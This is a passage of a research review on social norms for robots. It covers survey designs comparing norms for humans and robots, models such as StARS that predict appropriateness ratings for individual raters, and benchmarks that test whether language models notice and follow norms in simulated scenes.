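Nobody seems to have asked people to list the norms for a human and a robot in the same setting, or to say which of a setting's listed norms apply to each. The caregiver surveys come closest, but they compared judgments of conduct in care and did not collect a setting's norms. Researchers could do both with only small changes to the listing and recognition tasks.

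Researchers could show everyone the same picture of a patient's room and ask half of them what a nurse's aide is supposed to do there, and the other half what a robot that assists nurses is supposed to do. Both questions should be about someone else, because participants in the original task imagined being in the role themselves, and it is hard to imagine being a robot. About 30 people per group and question would be enough to find most norms that at least 10% of people would list.

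New participants would then judge all the norms from both lists, again for either the aide or the robot. This step matters because the robot's list may include norms that nobody would think of for a person, such as not recording patients. The invented figures below show the share of people who say each norm applies.

| Norm in a patient's room | Nurse's aide | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speak softly | 95% | 95% |
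| Announce yourself before entering | 80% | 95% |
| Sit down to talk with the patient | 60% | 10% |
| Keep out of the staff's way | 45% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

The averages are identical, but only one of the four norms has the same support for both, so researchers should test each norm separately. To show that support for a norm differs by less than 10 percentage points, they would need up to about 430 people per group, or about 150 per group if around 90% of people accept the norm.

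The survey should also include a picture of the robot, since people's judgments can depend on its appearance. Some respondents will reject the idea that norms apply to robots. In Malle's earlier dilemma studies, about 30% of participants dismissed the possibility of an artificial moral agent. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", a "no" from these respondents would look like a judgment that the robot need not speak softly. A third option, such as "this doesn't apply to a robot", would separate them from respondents who did make that judgment.

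Testing whether people react the same way to violations by robots and by humans would take far more participants. Suppose that breaking a norm lowers trust in a human by 0.5 standard deviations but trust in a robot by only 0.25. An experiment would need about 500 people in each of four groups (a human or a robot that keeps or breaks the norm) to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lawrence and colleagues had 30 per group. Showing each person several violations would reduce the number needed, but reactions to later ones would then depend on what people had already seen.

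Until someone runs these studies, designers can avoid part of the problem by asking specifically about the robot in their own surveys. Asking nurses what "a robot that delivers medication" is not allowed to do in a patient's room takes no more effort than asking about a human assistant, and designers then don't have to assume that the same norms apply to both.

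## Predicting which robot actions fit a scene

Since 2022, researchers led by Hatice Gunes at the University of Cambridge have shown people pictures of a robot in a room and asked how appropriate it would be for the robot to vacuum, serve drinks or start a conversation there, rather than asking them to list norms. A model then learns to predict the ratings.

A list of norms works best when a label such as "library" is enough to judge most actions. It works less well for a living room, where vacuuming may be fine when the room is empty but rude when guests are standing around the robot. Designers of a norm cube would have to define a variant of "living room" for every such difference. A model trained on rated scenes instead uses measurements such as the distance to the nearest person, so it can score an arrangement that nobody has rated. But like all appropriateness ratings, its scores don't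 distinguish required actions from those that are only permitted.

### Rated living rooms

Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022), in *Mind Your Manners!*, introduced the MANNERS-DB dataset. They used video game software to generate 1,000 pictures of a living room, randomly varying the number and positions of people, children and animals, which way everyone faced and whether music was playing. Their models used 750 of the scenes.

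Each picture showed the robot with either a circle around it, for actions in that area, or an arrow, for actions in that direction. The 16 actions, eight of each kind, included vacuuming, mopping and carrying food, drinks or furniture. About 15 online workers rated the actions in each scene from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate) and explained their ratings in their own words.

People rated most actions as more appropriate when the robot was farther from others, especially vacuuming, mopping and moving furniture. The exception was starting a conversation, which scored highest when the robot and the nearest person were close and facing each other.

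The scene mattered much more for some actions than for others. The table shows the intraclass correlation for each of six actions within the circle, which is the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between scenes. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise.

| Action | Single rating | Average over a scene's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping the floor | 0.34 | 0.86 |
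| Vacuuming | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Carrying big objects | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Carrying small objects | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Carrying warm food | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Carrying cold food | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The scene accounts for only 4% of the variation in individual ratings of a robot carrying cold food. Tjomsland and colleagues suggest that carrying food is less intrusive and that its appropriateness is more ambiguous. Some people may like being served by a robot and others may not, whatever the scene.

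### Two kinds of uncertainty

The researchers described each scene with 29 numbers, such as the number of children, the distance to the nearest group and whether music was playing. A small neural network used these to predict a rating for each action and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

They also trained a Bayesian version, in which each connection in the network has a range of possible strengths instead of a fixed one. To judge a scene, they ran it through this network 100 times, each time with strengths drawn from the ranges. This separates two kinds of uncertainty:

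total variance = variance of the 100 predictions + average variance the network expects among raters

The total uncertainty in a predicted rating is the sum of epistemic uncertainty, which is large when the network has seen few similar scenes, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is large when people disagree. Suppose half of the network's runs predict a rating of 2 and the other half predict 4, and the expected variance among raters is 0.25. The predictions have a variance of 1, which is the epistemic uncertainty, so the total is 1.25. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from a lack of data, and ratings of more such scenes would reduce it.

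The first part worked roughly as intended. In the examples the researchers show, it was higher for scenes with unusual features, such as an empty room. The evidence for the second part is weaker. The researchers report that it did not reflect disagreement in the real data because the raters agreed too closely, so they tested it on altered ratings. For seven of the eight actions, they set every rating to 1 in half of the data and to 5 in the other half. The network assigned more uncertainty to those seven actions. But the claim of high agreement is hard to reconcile with the table above, and such extreme artificial disagreement is much easier to detect than real disagreement.

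The predictions had an average error of 0.46 points for the ordinary network and 0.48 for the Bayesian one. All errors in this section are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Tjomsland and colleagues call this accuracy satisfactory, but how good it is depends on the action. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, predicting the same score for every scene would give an error of roughly 0.75 for vacuuming and 0.4 for carrying cold food. The Bayesian network's errors were 0.47 and 0.42, so it learned a good deal about when vacuuming is appropriate and probably almost nothing about when carrying cold food is.

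These errors also measure how far predictions are from a scene's average rating, but a robot in someone's home has to get along with particular people, whose ratings may be far from that average.

### Using people's reasons

Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024), in *GRACE*, used the explanations that raters had written. They worked mainly with a larger dataset, MannersDB+, which has 3,000 living-room scenes, three types of robot and nine actions. Their system has three steps:

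1. Predict from the scene's features whether people would agree about it.
2. If they would, use the ratings that a language model predicts from a description of the scene.
3. If they wouldn't, correct the language model's ratings using a person's explanation, such as "there is a child next to the robot".

The first step, predicting whether people would agree about a scene, barely worked. The researchers labeled scenes "certain" or "uncertain" by how much their ratings varied, then trained several programs to predict the label. The best program was right 64% of the time on the original dataset and 56% on the larger one, where guessing would get 50%. People shown the scenes did no better than chance at guessing whether others would agree (50% and 45%).

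One likely reason, which Doğan and colleagues also suggest, is that the larger dataset has only about three ratings per scene. Even if a community is evenly split over an action, three raters will all agree a quarter of the time, making the answer look certain.

In the third step, a language model sorted each explanation into seven categories, such as whether the person mentioned danger, a crowd or someone being busy. A neural network then combined these categories with the predicted ratings. The table shows how close several methods came to individual people's ratings.

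| Method | Error (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from a description of the scene | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary network from 2022, from the scene's features | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o's ratings corrected without explanations | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o's ratings corrected with explanations | 1.09 | 0.57 |

The last two rows cover only ratings with a usable explanation. On nearly all the data, the full method had an error of 1.10 and a correlation of 0.52. The 2022 network's error is much larger here than the 0.46 reported earlier, mainly because single ratings vary far more than averages.

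Explanations clearly help predict ratings, but each was written by the person who gave the rating, to justify it. An explanation can therefore nearly reveal the rating, as when someone writes that the robot is dangerously close to a child. A robot would have to get such an explanation before acting, when it could simply ask whether to go ahead. The method would be more useful if a reason given once, such as a worry about hot food near children, improved predictions for the same person in later scenes. Doğan and colleagues didn't test this.

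### Predicting each person's rating

A newer method from the Cambridge group learns each rater's preferences from that person's other ratings. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, published in January 2026, proposed treating a social robot like a service that recommends films. The framework has components for profiling each user, ranking the robot's options and keeping the system responsible. In July, *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) put the idea into practice with MannersDB+, a dataset of 9,238 annotations from 444 raters. Each annotation is one person's set of ratings for one scene, and there are about 21 annotations per rater but only three per scene.

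The usual method averages those three ratings and trains a model to predict the average. Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) still did this a month later in *Mind the Context*, which extended the data from the living room to five office spaces. Their model analyzed the room and the people in it separately, since starting a conversation may be fine in a crowded living room but disruptive in a meeting. Separating the two made little difference. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the average ratings, compared with 0.53 for a version that analyzed the whole picture at once.

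An average of three ratings is also a poor target for prediction for some actions. If raters agree as little as they did in 2022, differences between scenes account for about 58% of the variation in three-person averages for vacuuming, but only 12% for carrying cold food. The rest depends on which three people rated the scene.

StARS predicts the score a given rater would give an action in a given scene, instead of the average score. For each action, the data form a table with a row for each of the 444 raters and a column for each of the 3,000 scenes. Fewer than 1% of the cells are filled, and the model must predict the rest.

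### Matrix factorization step by step

StARS does this with matrix factorization, a standard method for recommending films. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain it with a map on which films and viewers have positions along two dimensions, one of them from serious to escapist. A viewer's predicted rating depends on how well the two positions match. The basic method works as follows:

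1. Give every rater and every scene a short list of random numbers, all of the same length.
2. To predict a rating, multiply the rater's list by the scene's list, number by number, and add up the products.
3. Compare the prediction with the real rating and adjust both lists slightly to reduce the error.
4. Repeat this many times for all known ratings.
5. Use the final lists to fill the empty cells.

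This works because different people rate some of the same scenes. If two people gave similar ratings to the scenes they both saw, their lists become similar, and one person's rating of a new scene then affects the prediction for the other.

StARS adds a list for each action, so that all nine actions can share what the model learns about raters and scenes. It also adds a description of the scene, which a neural network computes from features such as the layout and the distances between people. The full formula for the predicted score of rater u for action a in scene i is

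ŷ(u, i, a) = [p_u ⊙ (q_i + h_i) + h_i] · r_a + b_u + b_i + b

- p_u is the rater's list, which shows how much each aspect of a scene matters to this person.
- q_i is the scene's list, learned from its ratings.
- h_i is the scene's description, computed from its features.
- r_a is the action's list, which shows how each aspect of a scene affects this action.
- b_u, b_i and b are offsets for the rater, the scene and the data as a whole.

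The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and the dot means multiplying them and adding up the products. The model weights the scene description by what matters to this rater, adds the unweighted description, and scores how well the action suits the result. It then adjusts for how generous the rater is and how high ratings for this scene tend to be. The second h_i is the unweighted description, which the model can rely on when it has few ratings from a person or for a scene.

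### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each list has two numbers. The first measures how festive a scene is, and the second how many hazards it contains, such as children underfoot. In a real model, training produces the numbers, and they have no such labels. For a party with a toddler, let q = (0.2, 0.1) and h = (0.8, 0.4), which add up to (1.0, 0.5). The list for carrying drinks is (1, −1), because festivity makes this more appropriate and hazards make it less so. The list for starting a conversation is (0.4, 0).

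Ann cares a little about festivity and hardly about hazards, so her list is (0.5, 0.2). Ben worries about hazards, and his list is (0.2, 2.0). Cara has the same list as Ann but gives lower ratings to everything. The rater offsets are 0.4 for Ann, 0 for Ben and −0.9 for Cara. The scene's offset is −0.2 and the overall offset is 3.2. (The real model also rescales the ratings for each action, which this example leaves out.)

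For Ann and carrying drinks, the calculation is:

- Weight the scene by what matters to her: (0.5 × 1.0, 0.2 × 0.5) = (0.5, 0.1)
- Add the scene's description: (0.5 + 0.8, 0.1 + 0.4) = (1.3, 0.5)
- Match it with the action: 1.3 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.8
- Add the offsets: 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.2 + 3.2 = 4.2

| Rater | Carrying drinks | Starting a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Ben | 2.6 | 3.4 |
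| Cara | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.3 |

A robot that chose actions by their average score would start a conversation, although two of the three people would rather it carried drinks. The robot can serve each of them better if it knows who is in front of it. Cara's score for drinks is much closer to Ben's than to Ann's, but she and Ann rank the actions in the same order and differ only in how generously they score.

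### How much the predictions improved

Ozbey and colleagues added their method to five existing models for the living-room data and six for SocNav1, a dataset in which 12 people rated how suitable a robot's position was among people and objects. The method improved the predictions of all 11 models. The table shows the best model for each dataset.

| Dataset and measure | Scene only | With StARS |
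|---|---|---|
| Living room: correlation with individual ratings | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Living room: error (1–5 scale) | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Navigation: correlation with individual ratings | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Navigation: mean squared error (0–1 scale) | 0.018 | 0.013 |

For the living room, the predictions explain about 32% of the variation in ratings, up from about 10%. That is a large gain, but the model is still typically off by about a point on a five-point scale. The gain on the navigation data is small because the scene alone already predicts those ratings very well. This may be because people agree more about whether a robot is in someone's way than about whether it should serve food.

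Ozbey and colleagues also measured these gains on a randomly held-out fifth of the annotations, so the training data usually included other ratings by the same person and often other people's ratings of the same scene. A robot in a new home would have neither kind of rating. It could still use the scene's description, but it would have to learn its owner's preferences from scratch. Predictions improved fastest with the first ratings, which is encouraging, but the researchers varied the amount of data for everyone at once, so they didn't test how many ratings the model needs from a new person.

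### Habits of rating or real disagreement

Part of the gain may come from accounting for how generously or strictly people like Cara rate. According to Koren and colleagues, much of the variation in ratings comes from some users rating higher than others and some items being rated higher than others, not from how well a particular user and item match. StARS learns each rater's generosity as the offset b_u, while the models it was compared with had no information about the rater.

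Differences in how high raters score everything could account for the whole gain from StARS in the best living-room model. The model's squared error is 1.59 without StARS and 1.19 with it, a difference of 0.40. If raters differed only in how high they rated everything, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 points, then knowing each rater's offset would produce the whole gain. A spread of that size would not be surprising on a five-point scale. Ozbey and colleagues didn't test a version with only the offsets, so it is unclear from their results how much of the gain comes from differences like the one between Ann and Ben.

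A strict rater may just use the scale differently, but Cara may give low scores because she doesn't want a robot in her living room at all. In that case, the robot should do less around her. Her offset raises or lowers her scores for all actions together, so it has little effect on which action a robot chooses as best but a large effect on whether it acts at all. To find out what a low offset means, researchers could also have people rate a few human actions. If Cara is equally strict about a guest carrying drinks, her low scores are little evidence that she objects to robots.

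Ratings are also noisy. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) had ten people in China choose the robot actions they preferred in 1,800 scenes. Each person saw 20 of the scenes twice, without being told, and the researchers gave more weight to people who answered consistently. StARS has no such check, but its predictions of held-out ratings show that some of the differences between people are stable.

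Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict people's choices from a questionnaire about personality, trust in robots and similar traits. Adding a profile of the person's traits raised the average score of all 18 models. But the researchers tried ten versions of each profile and reported the one that worked best for each person and model, which exaggerates the benefit. Even the best profile sometimes did worse than none, lowering Qwen3-VL-8B's score for one person from 55.5 to 51.1 out of 100. The researchers picked the ten participants because their questionnaire answers differed most, so ordinary households may be less varied.

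### Whether a model of taste still learns a norm

StARS predicts what one person finds appropriate, which could be a norm, a personal conviction or a preference. Ann's liking for drinks at parties is probably just a preference, since she wouldn't reprimand a robot that served none. Ben's worry about the toddler is closer to a norm, because he would probably want any robot or guest to be careful.

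The model nevertheless contains an estimate of what the community as a whole finds appropriate. Replacing a person's list and offset with the averages for all raters gives the average of everyone's predicted ratings, which for the party is again 3.2 for drinks and 3.3 for conversation. This could be a better estimate than the plain average of a scene's ratings, which is too low when the three people who rated it happen to be strict. The model can take their strictness into account. Researchers could test this by collecting 50 new ratings for some scenes and checking which estimate is closer to them.

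The individual part is harder to interpret. If the raters' lists fell into a few clear groups, such as parents of small children and everyone else, each group might have its own norm, whereas an even spread would look more like differences in taste. MannersDB+ can't settle this because nobody asked the raters what they thought others would approve of. They also judged a stranger's simulated living room rather than telling a robot what to do in their own. Some of the disagreement could be between communities, since many of the raters may come from different countries.

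The distinction matters most when one person's preferences affect someone else. Suppose a robot's owner doesn't mind it carrying hot soup past a toddler. A model that has learned the owner's preferences will score this highly, and no term in the formula represents the toddler's interests. The robot needs a prohibition that the owner's preferences can't override.

Research on the RobotEQ datasets suggests a way to combine shared norms with personal preferences. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) has four people judge each action in a scene and keeps only the actions on which they clearly agree. The resulting norms are reliable but don't cover the disputed cases. Zhang and colleagues start with five actions per scene that already count as socially reasonable and ask which of them a particular person prefers. A robot could use the first method to rule out actions the community rejects and the second to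 choose among the rest. The disputed cases would still need another rule, such as asking the people in the room.

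## Testing whether robots apply the norms of the setting they are in

A model that predicts how people would rate a scene may still behave badly when it controls a robot there. Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel from a counter where people are waiting. It might have any of these abilities without the others:

- It says that one should queue when someone asks.
- It sees the people waiting and joins the queue without a reminder.
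- It follows a local rule that departs from custom, for example that anyone collecting medicine goes to the front.

Language models are already good at answering questions about American norms, at least. GPT-4.5 predicted average appropriateness ratings better than any single participant did. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how well models judge, notice and follow norms from inside a scene.

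### Choosing an action from a video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. The model has to choose the most appropriate next action and then the best justification for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the right answer is to get to dry ground first rather than step straight in or move away.

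The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right on 53.7% of questions, while people scored 92.4%. Without the video, it scored 22.1%, below the 25.3% it would have got by always choosing the same option, so the wording of the questions doesn't give away the answers. The researchers attributed more than 70% of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

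Some of the gap between models and people may come from questionable marked answers. In *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people who reviewed the actions marked as correct often objected that these actions neglected safety or coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the marked answer was to rake up the clippings, but the reviewers thought the person should finish the current strip. People can still score 92.4% on such questions, perhaps because they choose the marked answer as the best of five options even when they can think of a better one.

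Li, Ma and colleagues therefore asked models to propose an action and support it with visible facts. The 12 models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on how well their actions matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. But three people who did a similar task on 30 clips scored only 0.26. Low scores on this test mostly show that several actions can be reasonable in the same scene.

*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores on the *EgoNormia* questions. On 543 questions about clips that show other people, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action 66.9% of the time and GPT-4o 56.7%. GPT-4o scored only 45.1% on the full set, so these questions, or the way the researchers asked them, seem to be easier. Gemini 3 Flash may therefore be no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 58.9% on the full set.

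Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with something another person in the clip was doing. Gemini 3 Flash chose that person's action in 51.6% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 32.4%. When the replacement was an action from an unrelated video, its accuracy fell only to 62.6%.

Copying others is sometimes fine, so the researchers also wrote 1,000 questions about pictures where copying would clearly be wrong. One shows a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands. Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, which the batter was already doing. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 66.1%, compared with 94.5% for a person who answered 200 of the questions. GPT-5.4 was right 94.3% of the time when the best response was passive, such as watching, but only 50.9% when the best response was active.

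This matters for robots because a norm's context includes the agent's own role. A hospital robot with the same weakness might see a nurse adjusting a drip and conclude that it should adjust the drip too.

### Noticing a norm that nobody mentions

In *NormAct*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each controlled an agent in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven types of task. In every scene, the agent could reach its goal either by following a norm or by breaking it. The researchers ran each scene with three levels of hint. In the road-crossing task, the instructions were:

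- No hint: go to the trash bin across the road.
- Category hint: go to the bin, and follow traffic rules.
- Specific rule: go to the bin, and use the crosswalk.

The researchers scored the agent's actions and ignored its explanations. An agent that crossed the road outside the crosswalk counted as breaking the norm, even if it reached the bin. The table shows how often the models followed the norm across all tasks and on eight individual tasks.

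| Task | No hint | Category hint | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Respecting belongings | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Avoiding interruption | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoiding private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Washing a used dish | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Returning a shared object | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
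| Road crossing | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Queue waiting | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |

Without a hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Stating the rule raised norm compliance by 39 points, so the models often broke norms they were able to follow. The category hint alone, such as a general reminder about traffic rules, produced about half of this gain. A model that uses the crosswalk after such a reminder must have already learned about crosswalks, but it didn't apply what it had learned without the reminder.

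Even with the specific rule, the models broke the norm in 36.2% of trials. The rule hardly helped with crossing roads, and in queues the models did slightly worse with it than with the category hint. In both tasks the agent has to find the right place to walk or stand, so some of these failures may be due to poor spatial planning.

Hints could also make the models less useful. When told not to interrupt people in conversation, they complied in 92.7% of trials, up from 68.7%, but the share of trials in which they both complied and got directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Across all tasks, though, they both followed the norm and reached the goal in 20.3% of trials without a hint and 50.6% with the specific rule.

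The two scores of zero may exaggerate the problem. A robot would return a mop or wash a plate after reaching its goal, but each episode ended as soon as the model judged its task complete. A robot that stayed in the house might put the mop away later.

Several tasks also gave the model human needs, such as being hungry and wanting the bread on the table, or being tired after shopping with a grandparent. These tasks test whether a model can act like a considerate person, but people may expect something different of a robot.

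### Why retrieving general norms helped so little

The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help, which bear more directly on how to use a survey.

| Added to the instruction | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from NormBank | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A cue written by a small model that saw the scene | 50.2% | 46.0% |
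| A person's description of the relevant facts | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

NormBank, the collection in which workers specified when a behavior is expected, has more than 150,000 entries. A search program picked five based on the task, the visible objects and the location. Giving models these entries barely helped, but a description of the scene helped almost as much as the rule itself. The researchers conclude that models have more trouble identifying what matters in a scene than accessing general norms.

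That is probably right, but the comparison favors the descriptions. A person who knew the norm chose which facts to include, and some descriptions come close to stating it. The one for the private-room task includes an instruction to consider whether to enter the bedroom. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms included the relevant one, so the failure may lie in the search rather than in the idea of giving a model norms.

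A list of norms from a survey about one setting would be much shorter than NormBank. People listed about six prescriptions per scene, so a robot could load the whole list for a room without searching through it. The results would probably fall between those for the five general norms and those for the specific rule, but the experiment didn't test such a list.

This also qualifies the finding by Rezaei and colleagues that perception causes few errors. A model can correctly see a mop leaning against a wall without noticing that it belongs there. This could be called a failure of perception or of reasoning about norms, but in either case a list of norms might help the robot know what to look for.

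### Following a family's own rules

Kim and colleagues tested whether models follow stated local rules in 100 episodes about a family celebrating Seollal. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 passed 87%, GPT-6 Astra passed 85% and GPT-4o passed 37%. The margin of error for the top three is about 7 points, so the 2-point difference between them could easily be chance.

To pass, a robot had to do more than avoid what the rules forbid. In one episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam. A house rule says that nobody eats seaweed soup before an exam, and Grandma has said that the family may now share the rice cakes from the ceremony table. The robot passes if it gives Emma the rice cakes and never gives her the soup.

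In the eight runs the researchers describe, every model avoided the soup, but four models failed. Kimi K3 and a model the researchers trained still treated the rice cakes as off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol offered a rice meal and then found no cooked rice, and GPT-6 Astra said it would bring the rice cakes but never fetched them. The best models, which failed 13% to 15% of episodes, therefore did not always fail by breaking a rule.

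Models might do well on such rules because they already know Korean customs. To check this, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to, for example, serve children before elders or hand an elder an object with one hand instead of two. Across the seven models they ran, there were 57 cases in which a model passed the original episode, and in 56 of these it also passed the reversed one. In the remaining case, Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly searched its memory until it ran out of calls, which doesn't suggest that it preferred the original custom.

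This is good evidence that current models will follow a stated rule even when it contradicts custom. A model that relied on custom would have served the elders first and failed. The true failure rate could still be as high as 9%, or somewhat higher if cases from the same episode often fail together. The test also left out 20 model-episode pairs, ten of them involving GPT-4o, because the models in those pairs hadn't passed under the original rules.

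The benchmark supplied these rules in the instructions for every episode, so the models didn't have to discover any of them. The rules also came from one family's celebration, and even with some of them reversed, the test doesn't cover other households or cultures. Following a rule like "don't stay too long when a patient is tired" would require more judgment than following a serving order, which is easy to state and check.

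In the other episodes, the same models don't always act on the information they have about a household. In one, Arthur says he is going to wash up while holding the blue towel, which Margaret keeps for guests. Without being asked, GPT-6 Astra told him the towel was for guests, but GPT-5.6 Sol only said, "All right, Arthur."

### Working out a rule from reprimands

When nobody states the local rule, a robot has to work it out from how people behave and react. Li and colleagues tested this with 50 arbitrary rules of four types in NormGym, the simulated cafés and shops described earlier. The table shows how often models, in the layout where they had learned the rule, finished their task without breaking it.

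| Type of rule | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Stay out of a marked zone | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| Procedure | Alternate between moving and waiting | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | Use only the seats for one's own group | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% |

Both models did best on access rules, which depend only on where an agent goes. To learn the other rules, they had to track their own earlier moves, the other agents' positions or who was entitled to which seat. Hospitals have similar rules, such as who may use an elevator first. Each percentage comes from only 33 to 48 test episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

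The models applied what they did learn fairly well in new places. Claude Opus 5's success rate was only 4 points lower in unfamiliar layouts than in the familiar one. A robot that learned a rule in one ward might therefore be able to apply it in another ward with the same rule.

The stronger models' beliefs about the rule improved quickly during the first 50 of the 200 steps and hardly at all after that, although the models kept breaking it. A person in a new workplace would probably take repeated reprimands as a sign that they had misunderstood something.

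The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules it had mastered, this time giving all the other agents an unrelated, harmless habit. The model never treated the habit as the rule, and its score stayed perfect for six of the eight. This is better than the copying of quirks that Wynn and colleagues observed, but the test covered only rules that were easy for the model.

Li and colleagues trained a small model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. This raised its success on new rules of the same type from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

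These results strongly support telling a robot the rules. People on a ward would also not have to reprimand it before it learned them.

### How close this is to a robot in a real building

A hospital robot that uses surveyed norms has to identify the setting, retrieve the matching part of its Starting Norm Base and act on it. Test results are most encouraging for the last step. A robot with a current model and a short written list of rules for one room would probably follow most of those it is physically able to follow.

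Robots' ability to identify the setting they are in is largely untested. Kim and colleagues' simulator supplies the model with the room the robot is in and the identities of the people. *NormAct* provides a second image that labels objects with numbers. Neither test requires a model to infer from camera images alone that it is in a patient's room with a doctor present, and then switch to the norms for that situation.

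Retrieval is also mostly untested. A family's house rules fit into one set of instructions, but a hospital robot would need separate norms for each combination of room and role. If it retrieved the wrong ones, following them faithfully could make its behavior worse. Suppose it identifies the situation correctly 95% of the time, then finds the relevant norm 90% of the time and then acts on it 87% of the time. It would get everything right in only about 74% of cases. (The first two figures are guesses.)

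The rules in these tests are also simpler than surveyed norms, which vary in strength and which some people on a ward reject. Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, and *NormAct* counts a norm as either followed or broken. A robot that performs well on these tests could still be bad at choosing between a mild norm and a strong one. Models trained on rated scenes predict degrees of appropriateness, but the Cambridge researchers haven't tested whether using the models' predictions would make a robot behave better.

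The tests also provide little evidence about how quickly models apply norms. People needed about 1.1 seconds to accept a familiar prescription for a scene. In Kim and colleagues' simulator, the clock stops while the model computes its response, so a model could take a minute to decide whether to make way for someone and still pass, even though on a real ward the person would have walked around the robot by then.

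A hospital could test the whole process, from survey to robot behavior, with deliveries on one ward. Researchers would survey the norms for the ward's rooms, including at least one norm that departs from custom. They would compare versions of the same robot that receive no list of norms, the list for the entire ward, the list for the room the robot identifies as its location, or the list for the room it is actually in. The difference between the last two would show how much the robot's mistakes about its location worsen its behavior. Staff would judge each delivery without knowing which version they were watching.

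To detect an increase from 70% to 80% in the share of deliveries where the robot breaks no norms, researchers would need about 290 deliveries per version. At 20 deliveries a day, comparing two versions would take about a month.
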